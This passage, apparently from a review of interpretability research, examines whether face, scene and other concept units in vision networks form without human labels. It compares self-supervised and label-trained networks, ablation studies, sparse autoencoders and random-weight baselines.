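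All four kinds of unit formed, and they became more common and more selective in later layers. To check that the units weren't just responding to quirks of the grey pictures, Prince and colleagues tested them on 400 colour pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and a wider range of objects, and found that the units kept their preferences.

An untrained network also had units that passed the first test, but they were weaker and did not hold up. These are the results for the sixth layer, the first after the convolutional layers:

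| | Trained without labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words | 35.7% | 14.6% |
| Average *t*-value of the selective units | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Preferences carried over to the colour pictures | Yes | No |

The share of selective units is so high partly because, with 288 pictures in each class, even a slight preference is statistically significant. The *t*-values and the results on the new pictures are better evidence that training made a difference.

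Prince and colleagues also found all four kinds of unit in an AlexNet trained with a different contrastive method, although it had fewer body units, and in one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They point out that predicting 1,000 narrow categories also requires a network to make fine distinctions among pictures, so the two kinds of training may need similar features. If so, the task explanation accounts for both results. The comparison shows that labels aren't necessary for these units, but it is less suited to measuring how much labels add, because the self-supervised AlexNet had a slightly different design that used group normalization to stabilise its training.

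The face and text units in earlier label-trained networks might have depended indirectly on labels, but here the same kinds of unit formed without labels.

### What removing the units did

A unit could respond selectively to faces without the network using its response. To test whether the network used such units, Prince and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the finished network to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using a training method that favoured few connections. On average, the right category was among the classifier's top five guesses 61.5% of the time. They then set all the face-selective units in the first seven layers to zero and tested the classifier again without retraining it. They repeated this for the body, scene and word units.

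Each removal damaged different categories:

| Units removed | Categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face | Several dog breeds, and objects often shown with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
| Body | Animals and clothing |
| Scene | Places and large objects |
| Word | Insects, and objects such as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

Removing the face units lowered top-five accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories that depended most on them, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories using half the test photographs and measured the damage on the other half, so they didn't inflate the effect by picking categories whose accuracy had fallen by chance. Removing equal numbers of random units had no such selective effect.

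Removing a group of units tended to reduce accuracy more on categories that activated the group more strongly (an average correlation of −0.57). Silencing the face units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces, which suggests that the face units in different layers form a connected pathway.

The units formed before the classifier introduced human-made labels, so the labels can't have caused them. The labels did, however, determine which uses of the units the experiment could detect. The units' names describe them only loosely, since units chosen for preferring human faces mattered most for classifying dogs, and the word units mattered for classifying insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that the word units may matter for insects because insects and letters both have thin lines, or that ImageNet contains too little text to produce purer word units.

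### Eight networks and three sets of pictures

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) tested whether such units depend on a particular training method. They examined eight 50-layer ResNets, each trained on ImageNet photographs with a different self-supervised method, including SimCLR, Barlow Twins and three versions of MoCo.

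They searched for units with one set of pictures and tested them with two others:

- **Search set:** 150 pictures each of faces, scenes and objects. A candidate face unit had to respond more to faces than to scenes and more to faces than to objects, with *p* < 0.001 for each. They selected scene units in the same way.
- **Colour test set:** the pictures Prince and colleagues had used to check their own units, 80 each of faces, scenes, objects, bodies and words.
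- **Black-and-white test set:** 144 pictures of each of ten kinds, including adults' faces, children's faces, houses, hallways, cars, limbs and strings of letters. This set controls for brightness and the area each object covers.

In the final stage of all eight networks, the face units responded more to faces than to any other kind of picture in both test sets, and the scene units responded more to scenes, houses and hallways than to other pictures. Face-selective units made up 3.6% of the units in that stage on average, and scene-selective units 3.2%. Candidate units from the earlier stages did not keep their preferences in the test sets.

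The search criterion was about as lenient as the one Baek and colleagues used for their random networks, so the test sets were needed to separate robust units from weak ones. Janini and Cichy ran the same search on an untrained ResNet and found candidate units, but the units' preferences did not carry over to the test sets. They concluded that training, and not just the architecture, caused the robust selectivity.

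The test used the average response of each group of units, not the responses of individual units. An average over a large group can show a clear preference even if many units in it don't, so 3.6% is probably an upper estimate of the share of units that would pass on their own. The untrained network's failure is more convincing because its units failed even when their responses were averaged.

Eight ways of training without labels all produced face and scene units. The study did not include a label-trained network, so it can't show whether labels would have produced better units.

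### How closely the units match faces and scenes

Janini and Cichy then compared the units with the human brain. They scanned 32 people looking at 40 kinds of picture and averaged the response to each kind in the brain's best-known face region and scene region. Across the 40 kinds, the average correlation was 0.73 between the networks' face units and the face region, and 0.93 between their scene units and the scene region. When they left face pictures out of the first comparison and scene pictures out of the second, the correlations were lower but still substantial, at 0.59 and 0.83.

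These figures are averages over many pictures and units, so they describe broad preferences. Dipani and Ratan Murty found a poorer match using a more demanding test, which compared responses to individual pictures.

The face units responded more to animal faces and to objects that look like faces than to ordinary objects. They also responded more to round objects than to angular ones. But the face units in only one of the eight networks responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, while those in four responded more to objects. For pictures of eyes alone, the face units in four networks responded more than they did to objects, and those in three responded less. In people, the face region responded more to both cartoon faces and eyes than to objects.

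The scene units responded more to an empty room than to the same walls and floor rearranged into nonsense, so they were sensitive to layout. They were also sensitive to objects. In four networks, they responded more to pieces of furniture on a plain background than to an empty room, unlike the human scene region.

Self-supervised networks therefore seem to have units for something close to faces and scenes, but the boundaries of these categories differ from people's. Label-trained networks had similar problems, such as a "face" unit that responded to lions and a cat.

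### The same images with and without labels

Kataoka and colleagues trained one 18-layer ResNet with SimCLR and another with category labels. Both networks trained on the same small photographs, altered in the same ways, from 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. They differed only in their training target and output layers.

They tested the networks on the other 50 categories. For each pair of new categories, they averaged the network's responses to ten examples of each, then assigned each further picture to the category whose average was closer. Random guessing would be right half the time. The SimCLR network was about 89% accurate in an early layer and 86% in a late one. The label-trained network was less accurate in the early layers but reached about 90% in the late one.

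The networks also made similar mistakes. Kataoka and colleagues grouped the new categories by how often each network confused them, and both networks' groups matched human ones such as "large carnivores" about equally well. They also compared the networks' confusions with those of 2,750 people who had sorted another set of pictures. The SimCLR network's rank correlation with human confusions was between about 0.8 and 0.9 in every layer. The label-trained network's correlation was lower in its early layers and about the same in its deeper ones.

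When both networks were trained on the same images with the same alterations, labels made little difference to how well their best layers separated unfamiliar categories. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, because colour and overall shape might be enough to tell many pairs apart. The method also relies on distances between whole patterns of activity, which don't change when the activity space is rotated, so the two networks could score the same even if one had far more concept detectors than the other.

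Laina and colleagues compared many more networks, using a measure called reverse probing. Instead of predicting concepts from a network's features, they predicted the features from concepts:

1. Run ImageNet's photographs through a network and have a program sort them into 1,000 groups with similar features.
2. List the concepts in each photograph, using ImageNet's labels and other classifiers that detect objects, scenes, materials, textures and so on.
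3. Train a linear model to predict a photograph's group from its concepts alone, and test it on photographs it was not trained on.

The score is based on this quantity:

information = (uncertainty about a photograph's group) − (uncertainty left once its concepts are known)

With four equally large groups, the starting uncertainty is 2 bits. If the concepts narrow the answer to two equally likely groups, 1 bit is left, so the concepts provide 1 bit of information. Laina and colleagues rescaled the result so that they could compare networks:

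| Design | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | MoCo v1 | 55.9 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | SimCLR | 65.6 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | MoCo v3 | 71.5 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet labels | 83.2 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo v3 | 79.1 |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 81.5 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 94.4 |

The label-trained networks lead by about 12 points in each architecture. Some of that lead comes from the test itself, because its concepts include the labels those networks learned to predict, on the same photographs. A fairer test would leave out ImageNet's labels or use photographs from elsewhere. Architecture also matters about as much as labels do, since a transformer trained without labels scored almost as high as the label-trained ResNet.

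Reverse probing can detect combinations of concepts. For instance, two of the image groups from a self-supervised MoCo v2 network contained French horns. ImageNet's labels couldn't explain the difference between the groups, but adding "person" and related concepts did. The network had apparently separated pictures of French horns with people from pictures without them.

The four ResNet scores also help distinguish the effect of the task from the effect of regularities in the images. Three of these networks learned from the same photographs without labels, yet their scores differ by up to 16 points, more than one would expect if only the images mattered. Training time and other settings also varied, so the training target may not account for the whole gap.

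### Are the concepts on single units?

Reverse probing measures distances, so it can't show whether a network's concepts line up with its units either. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used rotation to study this alignment in convolutional networks and transformers.

They predicted one person's brain activity from a network's units, kept only the units that contributed most, and measured how well those few could predict the activity alone. They then did the same after rotating the layer at random. If a few units do better than a few random mixtures, the useful information is concentrated in particular units. As an upper reference, they also rotated the layer so that its new axes captured as much of the overall variation as possible:

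specialization = (score of the original units − score of random mixtures) ÷ (score of the best axes − score of random mixtures)

If the top 5% of units score 0.40, random mixtures score 0.30 and the best axes score 0.45, the specialization is (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30), or 0.67.

Robinson and Bonner compared transformers of the same design and found more specialization after self-supervised training, and after training on pictures with text, than after training on ImageNet's labels. One would expect the opposite if category labels pushed information into single units. However, the brain activity used in the comparison came from one person, and a unit that helps to predict it need not match any concept that people have named. The result shows that training without labels can make individual units specialized, but it doesn't show that these units are better concept detectors.

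Some of the specialized units were in transformer layers whose outputs have no non-linear step. This complicates the theory in the previous section, which suggested that units are special because a network applies its non-linear step to each one separately. Robinson and Bonner mention another possible cause, the program that adjusts the weights. Common versions keep a separate running record for every weight, which treats the network's own axes differently from rotated ones. This cause would be unrelated to labels or images.

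### Coarse labels and random labels

Another approach is to keep training on labels but change what they mean. Huang and colleagues found that replacing 1,000 narrow categories with 19 or 2 broad ones mostly changed the later layers. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* cites work in which training on broad labels, alone or combined with everyday ones, made a network's representations more robust and more like people's than training on narrow labels did. Neither result shows how many units match a concept under each set of labels.

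Random labels are a more drastic change. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can fit them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) then asked, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, whether such networks also learn anything useful.

Maennel and colleagues proved that, during training on random labels, the main directions of variation in a network's weights come to line up with those in the data. Networks first trained this way also learned a later task faster than networks that started from scratch, even after the researchers allowed for simple effects such as the size of the weights. Since the labels carried no information about the pictures, the benefit must have come from the pictures. This supports the view that images, rather than labels, cause simple features to form. But the main directions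 of variation in photographs are mostly broad patterns of light and colour, which are much simpler than what an airplane detector has to recognize. The researchers also found that the later layers, where object detectors usually form, can specialize in a way that hides the benefit.

Contrastive training resembles training on arbitrary labels, with one label for each picture and its altered copies. These copies always have something visible in common, whereas random labels group unrelated pictures, so the network has to memorise which pictures belong to which group. This difference may explain why contrastive training produces face and scene units while random labels are known mainly for producing simpler features, but none of these studies scored the units of both kinds of network in the same way.

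Labels may matter more for concepts whose examples don't look alike. *Influence of language on perception and concept formation* describes a network, modelled on areas of the human brain, that learned categories with or without verbal labels. Labels made a moderate difference for concrete categories and a huge one for abstract categories, whose members only partly resemble one another. That network did not learn from photographs, but the result fits the evidence from CLIP, where text linked a drawing of Spider-Man to a photograph of a spider.

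### ImageNet without its labels

Nearly all the self-supervised networks above learned from ImageNet or CIFAR-100. People collected these pictures by category, so the selection of pictures still reflects human categories after the labels are removed. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 photographs per category, even for objects such as harmonicas that would rarely appear in photographs taken at random. Cropping also works better on photographs of a single large object, because two crops are more likely to show parts of the same thing.

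Laina and colleagues found signs that this influence is strong. When they predicted a network's groups from ImageNet's labels alone, the score was 47.7 for MoCo v1 and 67.7 for MoCo v3. Adding all the other concepts raised the scores to 55.9 and 71.5. The groups formed by MoCo v3, the better method, were therefore closer to ImageNet's categories and depended less on other concepts, although neither method used the labels.

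The method may recover ImageNet's categories because they are natural divisions that any good method would find in any large set of photographs, or because people collected the photographs by category, using 1,000 categories. Results from networks trained on ImageNet can't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of images seems to affect which units form. Prince and colleagues found very few body units in their self-supervised AlexNet, and suggest that ImageNet may not have enough variety in poses and social interactions. Janini and Cichy examined 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and found that 34.6% showed a scene one could walk through, but only 0.2% showed an empty room. This may be why their scene units tended to respond to furniture. But the units still responded more to empty rooms than to rearranged walls and floors, so a network doesn't need many examples of exactly the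 right kind.

Training on more pictures of a concept, with detailed labels, doesn't necessarily help either. Prince and colleagues trained another AlexNet to recognise 3,372 people from photographs of their faces. Its features predicted activity in one of the brain's face regions less well (a correlation of 0.32) than the self-supervised network's face units did (0.58). The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of pictures, since the network never had to distinguish faces from other objects.

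### Street scenes and infant video

Street photographs are less tidy than ImageNet pictures because each one shows many things at once. In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on pictures from 50 German cities, using three different computed targets. For each picture, they then used hand-labelled outlines to find the combination of units that best picked out a concept such as "car". If a network separates concepts well, the combinations for "car" should be similar across pictures and different from those for "person".

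They tested five concepts (roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people) and measured how often a clustering program put a combination in the wrong group:

| Training | Error rate | Separability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 51% | 2.52 |
| Predicting where a patch belongs in the picture | 24% | 2.88 |
| Barlow Twins | 15% | 2.95 |
| Removing noise from the picture | 0% | 5.35 |

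All three targets separated the concepts better than random weights did, so self-supervised training doesn't need photographs that people sorted by object. The pictures and the design stayed the same, so the differences among the three again support the task explanation. Removing noise worked best, ahead of Barlow Twins, which the researchers say often confused cars with people because cars and people appear together. This fits the worry about cropping, since two crops of a street can easily show different objects.

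The test covered only five concepts, four of which together fill over 79% of the pixels. It also allowed combinations of units, so it doesn't show how many single units would count as detectors. Someone chose to photograph streets, so the pictures weren't a random sample of the world.

Video from cameras worn by infants comes closer to pictures that nobody selected. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examined CVCL, a network trained on such video and transcripts of the parents' speech. The researchers named its units with CLIP-Dissect, which matches the pictures that activate a unit with the words CLIP associates with those pictures. They found units for visual concepts that weren't in the network's training vocabulary, and using these units improved how well it recognized objects.

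This suggests that a network can form units for things its training text never names, even from an infant's untidy view of the world. But by the test used for captions, the parents' speech in CVCL's training data counts as a label, because parents often name what a child is looking at. The word "kitchen" in a transcript might also help produce a unit for ovens, as "airfield" may for airplanes.

The researchers also included a network trained on the same infant video with DINO, which uses no speech. Of the networks they examined, this one is the cleanest test of whether concept units can form without human-made labels or photographs sorted by category.

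## Concepts as directions instead of single units, 2022 to 2026

Most of the studies so far looked for concepts one unit at a time. A count of units can include poor detectors, because a unit may respond to several unrelated things. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, found one that responded to both dog faces and printed flowers. A count can also miss concepts that the network represents well without having a unit for them, as CLIP does with San Francisco.

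*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) gave early evidence of both problems. It used labelled pictures to learn a weighted combination of a layer's filters for each concept. Most concepts needed several filters, many filters helped encode more than one concept, and the combinations captured concepts better than single filters did. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a combination can copy the best filter by setting every other weight to zero, so only performance on new pictures can show whether the extra filters help.

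In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts, along with non-human ones, in order to solve complex tasks. But he argues that the evidence is against a second claim, which people often confuse with the first, that networks store each concept in its own unit.

Freiesleben's conclusion seems right for most concepts in vision networks. The "bus detectors" were unreliable, and the church generator's trees only partly disappeared when their 20 best units were removed. But a single unit can sometimes represent a concept, like the sentiment unit in the review-reading network.

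### More features than units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed an influential explanation for why some units respond to unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across the units. These directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere slightly.

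Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features, and that a unit's value can be negative:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Bed | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Lamp | 0 | −1 |

The test for a feature is to multiply the layer's two values by that feature's row and add the results. If only an airplane is present, this gives about 1 for the airplane and −0.5 each for the bed and the lamp. Replacing negative results with zero leaves only the airplane.

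If an airplane and a bed are both present, the layer's values add up to 0 and 1. The test then gives 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the lamp, so it still identifies both objects, but at half strength. If all three are present, the values cancel out, and the layer's output is the same as for an empty picture. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

Someone looking for highly active units here would find one airplane detector (unit 1), one unit that responds equally to airplanes and beds, and no detector for beds or lamps, even though the layer represents all three objects.

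Real layers have room for many more features. In a layer with *n* units, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, where identical directions overlap by 1. With 2,304 units, that is about 0.02, so tens of thousands of features could share the layer with little interference between any two.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to do this. Its training goes as follows:

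1. Run many inputs through the original network, whose weights stay fixed, and record one layer's activity for each.
2. The encoder turns this activity into a long list of feature values. It multiplies the activity by a set of weights, adds an offset, and replaces negative results with zero.
3. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activity.
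4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise this loss, averaged over the inputs:

   loss = (squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The second term is the sparsity constraint, and λ sets its strength. In the example above, an autoencoder with an airplane feature could describe an airplane with a single value of 1. One that used the two units as its features would need 0.87 and 0.5, a total of 1.37. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a 37% higher penalty, so training favours the airplane direction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few highest feature values for each input.

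Sparsity can therefore favour one set of axes over another in cases like those Locatello and colleagues described, where the data alone don't. The favoured axes match human concepts only if those concepts are what makes the activity sparse.

Training the autoencoder uses no human-made labels, and the features it produces have no names. To name a feature, a person or a language model describes what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Researchers then usually test whether the description predicts which other inputs activate the feature. Because this test depends on human vocabulary, a feature that tracks something real but hard to describe gets a low score.

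The autoencoder uses no labels, but that doesn't show where a concept came from either. If it finds an airplane feature in a network trained on ImageNet's labels, those labels may still have caused the feature.

### Does it find the right features?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data, because researchers don't know the true features of a real network. They generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, with the correct number of features and sparsity.

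When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the activity but found almost none of the true features; one found only 3 of 3,200. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in practice, the fourth kind found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

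An autoencoder can therefore describe a layer well with the wrong features, and it is most likely to miss rare concepts. A self-supervised network may have an airplane feature even if an autoencoder does not find it. The artificial features were independent of each other, whereas concepts such as beds and lamps are not, so the features of real networks may be even harder to find.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that small changes in an autoencoder's sparsity, number of features or training can produce very different features with similar reconstruction error. As a partial check, they use a concept bottleneck model, a network that learns a direction for each concept on a human-labelled list. They test whether adding a few of the autoencoder's directions with positive weights can rebuild each labelled direction.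 For example, a labelled direction for "furnished" would pass if it equalled 0.6 × bed + 0.8 × lamp, but would fail if it equalled bed − lamp, because that requires a negative weight.

In one account, supervised and unsupervised methods both choose a set of directions in the same space and differ only in how they choose it. Labels used to choose a direction only help people find one that the network already has.

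### Vision networks trained with and without labels

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) applies the same interpretability score to three vision transformers. DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and ViT is a standard design usually trained on category labels.

They trained autoencoders on each network's responses to small patches of a picture. To score a feature, they divided pictures into a 4 × 4 grid and had one program describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. A language model used the descriptions of five pictures that strongly activated the feature, and the feature's activity in each square, to guess what the feature responded to. It then used that guess to predict the activity in five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation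 between predicted and actual activity.

Averaged over three sets of pictures, the scores were:

| Type of autoencoder | DINOv2 (no labels) | SigLIP (text) | ViT (probably labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty on feature values | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Keeps the highest 20% of features | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Picks features one at a time, up to 100 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

DINOv2 scored higher than ViT in eight of the nine combinations of autoencoder and picture set, and higher than SigLIP in five. These results don't suggest that features are easier to describe when the network learned from labels. However, the networks were also trained on different pictures, and DINOv2's layer was half as wide as the others, so its autoencoder had twice as many features per unit. The type of autoencoder also affected the scores more than the choice of network did.

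The score may also favour textures. The descriptions covered texture, shape and colour in small squares, and many of the resulting explanations were rather generic. A survey with 16 participants tested two features, "branches" and "water". The language model's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, but the survey used only 14 pictures, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. DINOv2's good result therefore doesn't show that it has better features for whole objects.

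*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features directly with human annotations. The researchers applied autoencoders to CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes annotated with objects. They used F1 to score how well a feature matched a concept. F1 combines the share of the feature's activations that occur on pictures of the concept with the share of the concept's pictures that activate the feature.

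They also let up to three features represent a concept together. Suppose 100 pictures show a striped belly, and a feature is active on 40 of them and on nothing else. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4), or 0.57. If a second feature is active on another 40, the pair covers 80 of the 100 and its F1 is 0.89. In the CLIP results, small groups of features consistently matched concepts better than single features did.

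Even an autoencoder's features can split a concept into pieces. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples of CLIP's activity did better on the bird attributes than single features or groups of features, so CLIP represented more about the birds than the autoencoder had separated into features.

To check that the matches weren't coincidences, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one. Features matched to "spotted breast" should become active after that edit. Larger autoencoders often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits, so some of their extra matches probably reflected things that merely occur together. Klotz and colleagues report this problem both for autoencoders trained on CLIP and for those trained on DINOv2. They used a small version of DINOv2 and a large version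 of CLIP, so a difference between the two networks would be weak evidence about the effect of text.

### Random weights in the language model

Untrained networks were an important control in the studies of face-selective units, and they are just as important here. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on several versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

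- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token (a word or part of a word) at the input
- a control that kept the trained model but gave each token a fresh list of random numbers every time it appeared

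They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature based on the text that activated it most. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was larger in the smallest models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a language model learned the features.

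The features differed, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomized models, most features responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens that fit a single description. The score didn't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to describe.

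Random weights can produce such features because the same token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers transform that list without erasing the differences between tokens. The features therefore come mostly from splitting text into tokens, and the control destroyed them by making the input inconsistent.

Photographs differ from text because no fixed set of pixel values means "airplane". To have an airplane feature, a random vision network would have to respond alike to thousands of airplanes that look different, and the result for text doesn't suggest that it would. Heap and colleagues mention a similar contrast in chess, where earlier researchers found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't given to the network as ready-made words either.

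### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question. They kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
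- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They tested these on two language models. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 units and 73,728 features, one type of autoencoder scored as follows:

| | Variation reconstructed | Identifying a concept from one feature | Editing one fact |
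|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The middle column shows how accurately the best single feature distinguishes, for example, positive reviews from negative ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column is based on replacing some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but keeps French as its answer for the language Parisians speak.

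They also had a language model describe 200 features of each kind and use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They concluded that random baselines match trained autoencoders, so the usual scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The gap is small for the soft-frozen decoder, but that baseline is only partly random. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can gain an overlap of 0.6 with some other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer typically overlap by only 0.02. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen feature a long way towards something meaningful, and its encoder is trained without any constraint. Still, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum overlap to 0.95,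 the last two scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random features are interpretable, and it performs much worse than full training. Only about 30% of its features had an accuracy above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 after full training. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts, across the baselines, layers and models tested for significance. The random baselines come surprisingly close to full training on some scores, but they don't match it overall.

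The baselines do well partly because the language model is still trained. Its activity already contains information about sentiment and cities, and some of the 73,728 random directions will line up fairly well with a given concept by chance.

Checks of this kind have been less thorough for vision networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at the pictures that activated their features. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearly more coherent, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues used annotations and found a clear difference: their matching score was much lower for an untrained autoencoder, and the response to edited pictures fell to almost zero. There was little difference on a popular score that measures how similar a feature's top pictures are, so results that rely on that score are hard to trust.

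Chiaburu and colleagues randomized only the captions, by shuffling the descriptions of the patches. In one setting with DINOv2, this lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, which shows that the score depends on what the patches contain. The vision network and the autoencoder were both still trained, so the test can't show whether the score also depends on training either one.

### Presence and placement

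The question about labels now divides into two. Labels might put a concept into a network's representation, so that some combination of units tracks it. Or the concept might be there anyway, and labels might place it on a single unit. A count of detectors can't tell these apart. Here are some invented IoU scores for an airplane concept:

| | Best single unit | Best combination of units |
|---|---|---|
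| Trained with labels | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Trained without labels, if labels affect only placement | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Trained without labels, if labels affect presence | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector only if it scores above 0.04, so it would count one airplane detector in the first network and none in the other two. Only the last column shows whether the network trained without labels has learned less about airplanes.

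Tests that allow any combination of units help show whether a concept is present in a network. In the previous section, networks trained without labels did well on two such tests, one using Kataoka and colleagues' unfamiliar categories and the other using German street scenes. Networks trained with labels did better in reverse probing, but that test favoured them. The evidence suggests that common visual concepts can be present without labels, though labels may make some of them easier to extract.

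Presence is also a weak standard unless an untrained network fails the same test. Without that requirement, faces would count as present in an untrained vision network, and single words in an untrained language model. The scores for DINOv2 features have no untrained network as a baseline, so they don't measure how much of what the autoencoder found came from self-supervised training.

Evidence about placement has to come from comparing single units with combinations of units in the same layer. The rotation of AlexNet provided this comparison and showed that a network can name scenes without having concepts on single units. Robinson and Bonner's comparison also counts against labels as the cause of placement, though it measured brain activity rather than named concepts. The sentiment unit is further evidence against labels as the cause, because it formed without sentiment labels. Non-linear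 steps and penalties on activity are more likely causes than labels, for the reasons given in the section on theory.

The UniMoCo result is harder to classify. Training with more labels produced more detectors, but it isn't clear from the count whether the labels affected which concepts the networks represented or only whether single units represented them. Scoring the best combination of units for each concept in the same networks would distinguish these possibilities.
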